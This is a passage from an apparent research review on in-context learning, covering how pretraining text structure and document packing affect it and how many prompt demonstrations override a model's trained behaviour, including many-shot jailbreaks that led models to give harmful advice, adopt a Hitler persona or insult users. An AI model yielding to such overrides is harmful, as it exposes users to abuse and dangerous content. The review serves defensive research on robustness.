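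Models trained on text without parallel structures lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they were no worse at the tasks themselves. After further training on 128 examples of each task, the 345-million-parameter model scored 53.9% if parallel structures had been removed from its text and 54.0% if random tokens had been removed. The two phrases in a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average, so these patterns give a model practice at using fairly distant text.

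The size of the effect probably overstates how much models depend on these patterns. The random tokens appeared exactly where a pattern should have continued, so the models learned from the altered text that patterns break. Chen and colleagues intended this, because their models could already learn from demonstrations and had to unlearn that ability. Training on a corpus with fewer parallel structures might weaken the ability less. The effect was also smaller in larger models, falling from about 70% in the smallest to 38% in the largest.

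The experiment does not fully separate repeated formats from clustered words either. The version that kept repeated pairs could still remove a single word, such as "mortality", when it reappeared after a different word. All nine tasks concern formats and rules, so the results don't show whether models learn to continue a speaker's stance in the same way.

### Heads that represent a task

Trained models also seem to handle repeated words and repeated tasks with partly different components. A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from the outputs of certain attention heads, that represents a task such as naming a country's capital. Adding it to the model's calculations can make the model do the task without useful demonstrations. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that supply these vectors with the induction heads that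 copy word pairs, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They scored each head's contribution to a function vector as follows:

1. Record the head's average output over prompts that demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in a new prompt, so that its demonstrations no longer show the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

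Yin and Steinhardt then disabled the highest-scoring heads of each type and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy, but the two types are hard to separate. Although no more than 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads, the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without disabling any heads in the top 2% of the other type. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads then had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy.

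This may explain why performance on similar tasks clearly fell when Sabry and Belz removed the strongest induction heads. They did not control for the overlap, so some of those heads may also have supplied function vectors.

The older measure of in-context learning, which compares a model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th, gave the opposite ranking. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. So copying words helps a model predict ordinary text but contributes much less to following a set of demonstrations.

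Word repetition could still help indirectly. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may be a stepping stone to the more abstract ability. It can't be strictly necessary, because some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, and Şahin and colleagues' model developed task-representing heads without being rewarded for copying.

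### One hidden concept per document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offer a theory of in-context learning that does not depend on repeated words at all. Each document has a hidden concept $\theta$, which determines how its words tend to follow one another. In biographies, for example, a name usually leads to a nationality and then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to work out the concept from the words so far. It can then treat a prompt in the same way:

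$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta .$$

The model's prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", most of the weight goes to the biography concept, which predicts "Polish".

With $n$ demonstrations, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of $e^{n r}$, where $r$ is the average difference in log-likelihood per demonstration. If each demonstration is a third as likely under the wrong concept, $r$ is about −1.1, and ten demonstrations reduce that concept's relative weight by a factor of about 60,000. However, the joins between demonstrations are unnatural, since no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues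 prove that the right concept still ends up with the most weight if the evidence in each demonstration outweighs the confusion from the joins. Longer demonstrations help, and both the questions and the answers provide evidence.

They tested the theory on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Transformers trained on this text learned from demonstrations. Learning failed when the training text had only one concept, when its words followed one another at random, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. In one setting, a 16-layer transformer given 64 demonstrations reached 85% accuracy. Recurrent networks reached 96% in the same setting, although Chan and colleagues' recurrent networks never learned from context in the handwriting experiments. Inferring a document's concept therefore doesn't require the attention-based copying that helped in those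 experiments.

The concept could be anything that stays constant through a document, including the author's manner. Rude exchanges would then be evidence of a rude author, even if their subjects and insults differed. This extends the theory, though, because the concepts in the artificial text were only rules about which words follow which.

### Retrieving a known task or learning a new one

The failure on unseen concepts shows the limits of this account. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) distinguishes between task retrieval, in which the demonstrations identify a task the model saw in pretraining, and task learning, in which the model learns a new task from the prompt. A prompt full of rude answers probably requires only retrieval, since rude people are common in pretraining text, while an invented word list such as "dax: torm" requires learning.

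*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) found two ways of inferring a task in the same small transformers. In one experiment, each training sequence was a series of rolls of a biased die. Three common dice supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare dice supplied the rest. The models matched each sequence to a die they knew when there were few rare dice, but when there were many, they estimated the bias from the rolls, which also worked for new dice.

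The two methods used nearly independent parts of the models' internal state. When Yan and colleagues removed the part that represented the common dice, the models lost more than their entire benefit from context on those dice but only 12% of it on new ones. Removing another part eliminated 96% of the benefit on new dice and 4% on the common ones. Prompts to 12 pretrained language models produced a similar separation between familiar tasks, such as English to French, and odd variants of them, with one partial exception. In those models, however, Yan and colleagues observed the internal states without removing any part of them.

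They also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The matching persona's share of the internal representation rose from one third to 0.95. The starting value of one third is weak evidence of the model's trained disposition, because the three personas' shares had to add up to one and the usual assistant character was not one of them.

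Retrieval looks like the more plausible route to override for another reason. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2026) ran a large set of experiments and found that models had only a limited ability to learn unseen tasks from prompts and relied on regularities in the demonstrations.

A third possibility is that a long prompt is more likely to contain an example that resembles the final question. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) describes work by Bertsch and colleagues (2024), who restricted attention between examples and concluded that most of the gain from many demonstrations came from finding ones similar to the question. They tested only classification, where the label of a similar example is often correct. A rude answer about boiling eggs would not answer a question about tides, so the model would have to copy its tone but not its content.

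### Demonstrations that change a whole persona

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test repeated stance more directly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would say a particular statement. Each set has a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, who answers "Yes" to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

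As the number of demonstrations grew, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers changed slowly at first, then shifted quickly to the persona and levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues (2025) chose question sets that they expected to produce a nearly complete shift within 128 demonstrations, so other traits may take longer. The model could also have copied its answers from similar statements earlier in the prompt, since all the questions in a set concern the same character.

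Berczi, Kim and colleagues largely ruled out that explanation in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* by testing on unrelated questions. Their demonstrations were harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler in question-and-answer form, such as a birthplace near the German border or a taste in music. No single fact identified him. When asked for its name, parents or birthplace, Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time with about six facts and almost always with 15.

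The model also expressed different views. Berczi and colleagues asked it five open questions, on subjects such as gender roles and ruling the world, and had another model rate the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (how acceptable they were). The average fell from about 92 to 53, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions. The demonstrations contained no opinions for the model to copy, so it must have linked the facts to a speaker and then behaved in other ways that fit that speaker.

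Lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds caused almost no change of persona, even with 90 examples. These lists repeat a format and a subject but do not describe one well-known character. The result is good evidence that repeated words and formats are not enough to change behaviour broadly. It also fits the idea of retrieval, since a model can adopt a persona quickly only if pretraining text has already described it.

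Llama seems to be mostly acting when it adopts a persona in this way. When a reader put 15 of the facts into a single message, Llama sometimes commented on the profile they seemed to form instead of adopting the persona. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen the same behaviour and that the effect is "largely role-play".

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted a model with up to 32 facts about each of 15 historical personas. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones, and checked whether the persona changed its scores. For Charles Darwin, one test statement was that an invisible "aether" transmits light, which people of his time accepted. The demonstrations changed what the model said but had little effect on what it represented as true. False statements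 that the persona would have accepted did score somewhat higher than those he or she would have rejected. Shuffling facts between personas removed this difference, so it depended on the prompt having one consistent speaker.

An override of trained behaviour concerns only what the model writes, so role-play is enough for one. A model that plays a rude character throughout a conversation gives its user rude answers, whatever its internal states represent.

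The format in which a stance appears may also matter. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) in which narrow harmful examples lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that human-written documents did not reliably cause it, while instruction-and-response pairs made from the same content did. These experiments changed the models' weights, so they are only indirect evidence about prompts. They suggest that a model may not adopt a stance in its own answers unless the examples of it look like an assistant's replies, as the demonstrations in an override prompt do.

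### Is word burstiness the wrong statistic?

The evidence so far favours the objection that word-level burstiness measures the wrong thing. Models lose much of their ability to follow demonstrations when patterns are removed from their pretraining text, even if repeated word pairs remain. Larger models follow demonstrations mainly with attention heads that represent tasks, and personas change in response to facts that share few words.

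One reply is that repeated words and repeated behaviour have a common cause. In the mixture models of word counts, a word's first uses indicate what sort of document it appears in. Xie and colleagues' hidden concept extends this idea from word rates to patterns. A document with one subject and one author will tend to repeat its vocabulary and its manner. Word burstiness would then be a useful sign of coherent documents, even if the model learns from the coherence rather than the repeated words. That would also explain why Sabry and Belz saw so little improvement from adding repeated strings of random tokens, which have neither a subject nor an author.

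The weakness of this reply is that subject and author can vary separately. On talk.origins, a thread about evolution could keep using the word "theory" for days while the writers disagreed in every message, so its words would be strongly clustered but its stance would constantly change. A collection of one critic's reviews of unrelated films could have weakly clustered words and a consistent stance. Scientific papers would raise a corpus's word burstiness through their technical terms, but most share much the same formal voice.

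To teach a model to follow a speaker's stance, a corpus would need authors who differ from one another but each stay much the same throughout a document. If every author were polite, a model could store politeness in its weights and would never need to infer it from the context. The artificial text with a single concept failed to produce in-context learning for the same reason. Word counts don't directly measure differences between authors or consistency within a document, so they are a poor basis for comparing corpora from different genres.

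### Measuring recurrent behaviour in a corpus

Researchers could measure repeated behaviour directly by applying Church's split-document method to traits instead of words. They would divide each document into passages, record who is speaking, and have a language model rate each passage for a trait such as rudeness. They could then compare how often all authors are rude in the second half of a document with how often authors who were rude in the first half are rude again in the second. If the rates were 2% and 40%, authors who had already been rude would be 20 times as likely to be rude in the second half as authors overall.

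Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) already use part of this method in *Stories in Space*. After each sentence of a story, they have a model rate how happy or sad the story is from 0 to 10, and average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. Measuring recurrence would require the model to rate each passage alone, because a rating of the whole story so far also depends on earlier passages. Even unrelated passages would then seem to share a mood.

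Some subjects provoke more rudeness than others, so the baseline should account for subject. Shuffling passages between documents on the same subject would keep the subject's effect and remove the author's. Researchers should also separate repeated rudeness by one speaker from rudeness that spreads between speakers. The demonstrations in an override prompt show the first kind, while an angry forum thread may contain mostly the second.

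Researchers could use the training-step score of Chen and colleagues to measure an author's consistency without choosing traits in advance. They could train a model for one step on a columnist's answer about slugs, then test whether it predicts the same columnist's answer about roses better than another columnist's. The score would pick up spelling habits and favourite phrases as well as rudeness, so it would measure consistency in general.

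Chen and colleagues come closest to such a measurement in real pretraining text, but they score phrases and do not track speakers. The other corpus studies described so far count words or word pairs. Measuring word clustering and speaker consistency in the same corpora would show how strongly the two are correlated. Refusals would probably be the hardest behaviour to measure, since few ordinary documents show one person turning down request after request.

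## Rearranging real pretraining text

Developers can make a corpus burstier by changing which documents appear together in training, without editing the text. Most documents are much shorter than the sequences a model trains on. Fewer than 5% of the documents in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, exceed 2,000 tokens, according to *In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023). Developers therefore pack several documents into each sequence, separated by a marker, and cut off the last one where the sequence is full.

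The usual method picks these documents at random. A sequence might contain a pancake recipe, a report on the World Cup and a review of a vacuum cleaner. When the model predicts the words of the report, it can attend to the recipe, but this doesn't help. If the developer packs three World Cup reports together instead, "FIFA" and "prize money" recur throughout the sequence, and the first report helps the model predict the second. Every word is as frequent in the corpus as before, but its uses are more clustered.

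This is the closest that experiments on real language models have come to varying burstiness alone. It is still imperfect because related documents share facts and formats as well as words.

### The same documents in a different order

Shi and colleagues trained models of 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens from Common Crawl. Some models read the 235 million documents in random order, and others read them in an order that kept similar documents together. The ordering worked as follows:

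1. A retrieval model converted the first 512 tokens of each document into a list of numbers, and a search over these lists found the ten documents most similar to each one.
2. A filter removed near-duplicates.
3. Starting from a document with few links to others, an algorithm moved to the most similar unused neighbour, and then to that document's most similar unused neighbour. At a dead end, it jumped to another document with few links.
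4. The documents, joined in this order, were cut into sequences of 8,192 tokens.

Each document appeared only once. For comparison, Shi and colleagues trained models on a simpler arrangement that packed each document with its nearest neighbours, so documents close to many others appeared in many sequences.

Two of their tests, NQ-Swap and MemoTrap, create conflicts between the context and the model's memory. NQ-Swap pairs a question with a passage in which another name has replaced the correct answer. If the passage says that Agatha Christie wrote *A Room of One's Own*, the model scores only if it answers "Agatha Christie". In MemoTrap, an instruction creates the conflict. The model might have to complete "Better late than" with "early", and it fails if it writes "never". The table gives scores out of 100.

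| Test | Random order | Similar documents, with reuse | Similar documents, each used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 39.6 | 42.1 | 45.8 |
| MemoTrap | 48.4 | 54.3 | 56.2 |
| Learning from 32 demonstrations | 66.0 | 61.8 | 71.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.6 | 36.0 | 43.2 |
| Natural Questions, closed-book | 17.0 | 13.5 | 17.0 |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 49.3 | 40.2 | 48.0 |

In the closed-book tests, the model answers factual questions from its weights, with no passage to consult.

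Reordering the documents raised both conflict scores by about 16%, but better reading could explain much of the gain on NQ-Swap. To answer "Agatha Christie", a model has to find the name in the passage as well as favour the prompt over its memory, and the models trained on reordered documents were also 15% better at ordinary reading comprehension, where nothing conflicts. MemoTrap has no passage to search, so its gain is better evidence of a shift towards the prompt, although models that are good at following instructions also do well on it.

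A model can also score higher on these tests because it has memorised less. The models trained with reused documents did worse than the random-order models at reading comprehension and at learning from demonstrations, yet they did better on both conflict tests. Their closed-book recall was much lower, so they probably had fewer memorised answers that conflicted with the prompt. This explanation works less well for the models that read each document once. Their recall was unchanged on Natural Questions and only slightly lower on TriviaQA, a drop that Shi and colleagues attribute to weaker memorisation.

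The grouped documents had to be similar but not near-duplicates. In tests with 1.5-billion-parameter models, perplexity on Wikipedia was 8.2 with random documents, 7.9 with documents from the same broad topic and 7.3 with nearest neighbours. Leaving near-duplicates in the data raised it to 8.3, which eliminated the benefit. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model can then copy from the previous document.

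Post-training might also reduce the benefit. After Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their models on tasks with long documents, the models pretrained on reordered text scored only about 5% higher on average (34.1 against 32.5). The researchers suspect that fine-tuning removed part of the advantage. Their other tests used models with no post-training, which had no trained politeness or refusals to override.

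### Burstier sequences or fewer distractions?

Shi and colleagues did not measure the burstiness of their sequences. Zhao and colleagues did, using the Zipf coefficient, which is lower when a sequence repeats more of its topical words. They trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and compared three ways of packing documents:

- random documents from all sources
- random documents from a single source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub
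- similar documents, each chosen from a pool of 3,072 because it shared distinctive words with the one before.

They also trained models with masking between documents. Normally a model can attend to everything earlier in the sequence, including unrelated documents. Masking blocks that attention, so the model processes each document as if it were alone. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2024 that open training software rarely used masking because developers expected it to slow training. In their implementation, masking reduced training speed by 4%.

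| Sequence length | Method | Zipf coefficient | Learning from demonstrations | Closed-book recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | Random, all sources | 2.122 | 63.5 | 10.3 |
| 2,048 | Random, single source | 2.119 | 65.0 | 11.1 |
| 2,048 | Similar documents | 2.107 | 70.9 | 11.3 |
| 2,048 | Masking | 2.119 | 70.5 | 11.6 |
| 8,192 | Random, all sources | 1.976 | 62.4 | 8.0 |
| 8,192 | Random, single source | 1.951 | 66.0 | 7.9 |
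| 8,192 | Similar documents | 1.925 | 69.5 | 8.2 |
| 8,192 | Masking | 1.952 | 71.2 | 11.0 |

Without masking, models learned better from demonstrations when their training sequences were burstier. The evidence for this is a comparison of three packing methods at each length, and their coefficients differ by less than 3%. Packing similar documents together also slightly improved closed-book recall, whereas in many of the handwriting experiments, better use of the context came with worse memory.

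Masking doesn't fit the pattern, because its coefficient is practically the same as that of single-source packing but its accuracy with demonstrations was more than five points higher. At the shorter length, masking did about as well as packing similar documents, and at the longer length it did better. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest that burstier sequences may help only because they contain fewer distractions.

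Two other results support this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues put an unrelated 256-token document before another document, the unmasked models still gave roughly half their attention to the unrelated one at the 256th token of the second. Models trained on similar documents gave it somewhat less. Both remedies also helped with computer code, where perplexity on GitHub text at the longer length fell from 7.5 with random packing to 5.5 with similar documents and 5.0 with masking.

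However, masking is a weaker counterexample than the table suggests. The Zipf coefficient describes the whole sequence, but a masked model can use only one document at a time. Masking keeps each word's repeats within a document and removes the unrelated text around them, so the text the model can use may well be burstier than the full sequence. According to the formula for learning time in *The emergence of sparse attention*, masking speeds up learning by reducing the text to search, and packing similar documents does so by adding relevant items.

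If related documents did more than replace distracting ones, models trained on them should beat masked models. At the longer length, they clearly did on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, scoring 14.5 against 12.6. Masking was slightly better on most other reading tests at that length. Shi and colleagues had no masked models for comparison, so less distraction could explain part of their gains too. Because Zhao and colleagues did not test context-memory conflicts, it is unclear whether masking would have raised those scores as well.

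Choosing pretraining text for its effect on in-context learning gives similar results. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Xiaochuang Han and colleagues used gradients to find a small amount of pretraining text that supports in-context learning. Further training on this text improved in-context learning. The text was bursty, but Han and colleagues did not select it for burstiness, so another property could be responsible. Zhao and colleagues also cite Yuxian Gu and colleagues (2023), who improved in-context learning by packing together documents containing similar tasks. Grouping documents by task is closer to the repeated behaviour in an override prompt than grouping them by topic.

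### Copies scattered across a corpus

Packing puts related text in the same context window. Copies of a duplicated document are usually far apart, so a model can benefit from the other copies only by memorising the document.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) found in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* that such copies can do surprising damage. In their main experiments, 90% of the training tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small set of text repeated many times. The number of repeats that did the most harm depended on model size. An 800-million-parameter model that saw 0.1% of the data 100 times performed almost as badly as a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats. Repeating a large set a few times, or a tiny set very many times, did much less harm.

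Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with a rough calculation. A model of 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and one half that size has a loss of about 2.2. Suppose the larger model uses so much capacity to memorise the repeated text that it predicts everything else only as well as the smaller one. If the repeated text makes up 10% of the data and its loss falls to zero, the average loss is $0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$. This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorising. The damage is smaller when the repeated set is tiny, because memorising it takes little capacity, or when the set is large and repeated only a few times, because the model can't memorise it.

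Repeating training data harmed copying more than general prediction. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. With only 3% of training tokens repeated, the worst number of training repeats made some models copy like models a third of their size, while their general loss rose only to that of models about 15% smaller. In one set of two-layer models, extra copies of the paragraph normally made the next copy easier to predict, but they made no difference in models trained with the worst number of repeats.

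The evidence that duplicates damage induction heads is less direct. Prefix-matching scores fell by more than the general loss would predict, but only when a small share of the training data was repeated. Hernandez and colleagues also examined a two-layer model but found no clear evidence that its induction head had become less active or that other heads were interfering with it.

A follow-up, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* by Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), confirmed the harm with a more modern training recipe. With 10% of tokens again repeated, a model of 344 million parameters did worst at about 155 repeats. A model trained without repeats could have reached the same loss with 67% of the computation. Smaller models did worst at higher numbers of repeats, about 1,400 for a model of 34 million parameters. Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the pattern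 in a linear regression, which has no attention heads, so damage to induction heads is not needed to explain the rise in general loss. It may still explain the unusually large damage to copying, which the follow-up did not test.

Repetition within a window gives a model practice at using its context, while repetition across the corpus rewards memorising, so the two may have opposite effects on override. A heavily duplicated corpus might make a model's trained behaviour harder to override by weakening the model's ability to copy, though none of these experiments tested that.

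### Does repetitive text cause repetitive output?

Language models often get stuck repeating the same phrase when software always picks the most probable next token. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave 16,000 sentence openings to a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and 82% of them led to repetition. Such a loop resembles an override in that the model continues a pattern in its context and each repetition makes the next more likely.

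Researchers disagree about why language models produce repetitive text. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) contrasts explanations based on the training data with those based on the trained network, such as its copying circuits. The best evidence for the training-data explanation comes from a 2023 experiment in which Li and colleagues sorted five datasets by how repetitive the text was and trained GPT-2 models on the different portions. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. To show that the link was causal, Li and colleagues blocked some of the attention to repeated words during training.

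Hernandez and colleagues found that repeated data weakens copying, but they studied whole passages repeated across a corpus, while Li and colleagues studied words repeated within a text. This difference probably explains the apparent conflict between their findings.

Vera Zúñiga looked for differences between models trained on the same corpus. The test starts a model from two random tokens and repeatedly takes its most probable next token, given only the last two. The result is the share of 96 starts that end with one token repeating forever. Among models of roughly 150 million parameters trained on the Pile, the share was 43% for Pythia, 5% for GPT-Neo and zero for two models with other architectures. For a larger Pythia model, removing duplicates from the corpus lowered the share only from 46% to 43%. But the deduplicated version was trained on almost one and a half passes through its smaller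 corpus, which reintroduced some repetition.

The training text alone therefore does not determine this behaviour. However, the test is very unlike ordinary writing, and in four of six models the effect disappeared when the model had access to the last 16 tokens instead of the last two. Vera Zúñiga also points out that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data.

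Part of the disagreement may be because loops have more than one cause. Mahaut and Franzon took phrases that a model had repeated after ordinary text and put two copies of each into a new prompt. The model produced the same loop in both cases. After ordinary text, its confidence was high from the first repetition, and many attention heads contributed a little. After the prompt with copies, its confidence started low and rose quickly, and some heads counteracted the repetition more strongly with each cycle, though not enough to stop it. The prompted loop is the better comparison for an override, since the pattern comes from examples the user supplied.

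### What else decides context-memory conflicts

Reordering the documents changed the two conflict scores by six to eight points. Other factors can have much larger effects, which may be why studies disagree about whether models follow their context or their memory. The survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) cites evidence for both. In one study it describes, models readily followed a coherent document that contradicted their memory, but tended to return to the memorised answer when the prompt also contained support for it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that when a prompt contained one source and nothing that called up the competing memory, four of five models followed the source at least 94% of the time, whether or not they were sure of the memorised answer.

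Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with short prompts that make a false claim, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then ask about it. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often. Most models also gave it more often for countries that people write about often, but the largest Qwen3 models did not. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even rare facts well. Small models sometimes followed the prompt only because they had never learned the true answer.

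The kind of fact matters, as well as how well the model knows it. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a false context changes a model's answer more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly. This is surprising if one expects stable facts to be stored more firmly.

In experiments by Fouilhé and colleagues, post-training made Qwen3 models give the memorised answer less often, by 12.7 percentage points on average, but made the instruction-tuned Ministral models give it 20.9 points more often. All the models received plain text without the usual chat format, so the shifts may differ in a real conversation. Still, the result makes it harder to trace a difference between two assistants to their pretraining text.

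The wording of the prompt mattered most. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised capital with one phrasing of the question, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of". Researchers comparing two corpora could easily miss a difference of a few points unless they used identical prompts or averaged over many phrasings.

The right balance between context and memory also depends on the task. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave models the same conflicting passages with different instructions. Conflict hardly affected tasks that required only copying a sentence, but it did affect tasks that required knowledge, even when the instructions stated which source to use. When told to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89% of the time with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 72% with one that contradicted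 it implausibly, and 34% with one that contradicted it plausibly. This kind of plausibility may help an override prompt, since a rude but correct answer to a question about boiling eggs contains no false facts for the model to reject.

Length and repetition can have opposite effects. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when the context conflicted with a model's memory, models relied more on memory as the context grew longer. But Sun and colleagues found that repeating the conflicting passage made models rely on it more, and that this worked about as well as adding an explanation of the contradiction. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, stating the false capital twice instead of once made every size of Pythia choose it 85% to 97% of the time, and stating it four or eight times added little more. A long override prompt adds both length and repetition, but it repeats a manner of answering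 rather than one word that the model could copy.

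## How many demonstrations override trained behaviour

The context-memory conflicts above mostly came from a false claim in a short prompt. Demonstrations can instead create a conflict by showing a familiar task done wrongly. Suppose a prompt lists film reviews with every label flipped, so that positive reviews are labelled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model will label a new review correctly if it ignores the demonstrations and incorrectly if it follows them. If it does neither consistently, it will be right about half the time. Accuracy therefore has to fall well below 50% to show that the demonstrations have replaced the trained behaviour rather than only disrupted it.

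### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) used this test while flipping a growing share of the labels. Large models' accuracy fell below chance when most labels were flipped, while small models kept giving the usual labels. GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance, even when every label was flipped. The demonstrations had weakened their trained association between praise and "positive" but had not reversed it.

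*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) similarly reports that small models' answers matched the flipped label about half the time, 51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another. The paper also reports an override rate of exactly zero, but that figure is uninformative because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible.

Small models do not always fail, though. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with 1.2 to 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. One of them was a state-space model, which does not use attention, so attention heads that copy earlier text can't be the only way to learn flipped labels.

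Post-training can make it easier or harder for demonstrations to override trained behaviour. Instruction tuning, the supervised stage that teaches a model to follow requests, made models worse at following flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning that restored this ability, using tasks in which arbitrary symbols replace the usual labels, so the model has to work out what each label means from the demonstrations. The tuning data contained no flipped labels. Because both changes happened after pretraining, models pretrained on the same corpus differed in how readily demonstrations overrode a trained association.

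Most of this work tests whether demonstrations override trained behaviour, with less attention to how many are needed. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) varies the number from zero to 32 for models that take images as well as text. Its prompts contain equal numbers of each answer where possible, so a model cannot improve simply by giving one answer more often. Longer prompts came into use around 2024. Anil and colleagues cite several studies from that period, including one by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, in which the benefit of adding demonstrations often levelled off only after very many.

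### From five demonstrations to 256

Anil and colleagues were the first to measure how hundreds of demonstrations override safety training. They tested whether demonstrations could make models give harmful advice, agree with statements typical of traits such as psychopathy, and insult a user who had asked a harmless question. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, five demonstrations had no visible effect, and 256 worked consistently. For harmful advice, the success rate was still rising in the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. On the trait questions, which need only a "yes" or "no", about 128 demonstrations were enough for all five models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

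These counts make the change look sudden, but the underlying probability rose smoothly. On every task, the average NLL of the undesired answer followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $n$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

The intercept $C$ is the curve's height above its floor at one demonstration. The formula is undefined at zero demonstrations, but Anil and colleagues treat $C$ as a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is without any. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the curve falls, and $K$ is the floor, which the NLL approaches but never passes. If $K$ were 2.3, the typical probability of the answer could not exceed 10%, however long the prompt. When $K$ is zero, plotting the NLL against $n$ on log-log axes gives a straight line with slope $-\alpha$.

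### What the intercept and exponent mean

With the invented values $C = 10$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$ for a rude reply, the NLL after one demonstration is 10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The probability rises to about 1% after five demonstrations and to 37% after 100, when the NLL is 1. Counting rude replies in a small sample would probably show no effect after five demonstrations and a clear effect after 100, even though the curve has no jump.

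Now compare two ways of making this model more resistant. One doubles the intercept, and the other halves the exponent.

| Demonstrations | NLL with $C=10$, $\alpha=0.5$ | NLL with $C=20$, $\alpha=0.5$ | NLL with $C=10$, $\alpha=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 64 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 256 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Number needed for an NLL of 1 | 100 | 400 | 10,000 |

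At 16 demonstrations the two changes do equally well. After that, the model with the lower exponent is much harder to override. With no floor, the number of demonstrations needed to bring the NLL down to some level $L$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is 4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.25. Whether that is enough protection depends on the size of the context window. At 50 tokens per exchange, a 4,000-token window holds 80 exchanges, too few to reach an NLL of 1 in any of the three columns, while a million-token window holds 20,000, enough in all three.

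### Some behaviours give way much sooner than others

The number of demonstrations needed also depends heavily on which behaviour they show. Ackerman and Panickssery measured several behaviours on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before adding any defence. The table gives the share of 100 replies in each condition that two other language models judged inappropriate, with a range where the judges differed.

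| Behaviour demonstrated | No demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 48 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 2% | 42% | 96–97% |
| Harmful answers, first set | 5–8% | 4–7% | 44–46% |
| Harmful answers, second set | 1% | 6–7% | 29% |
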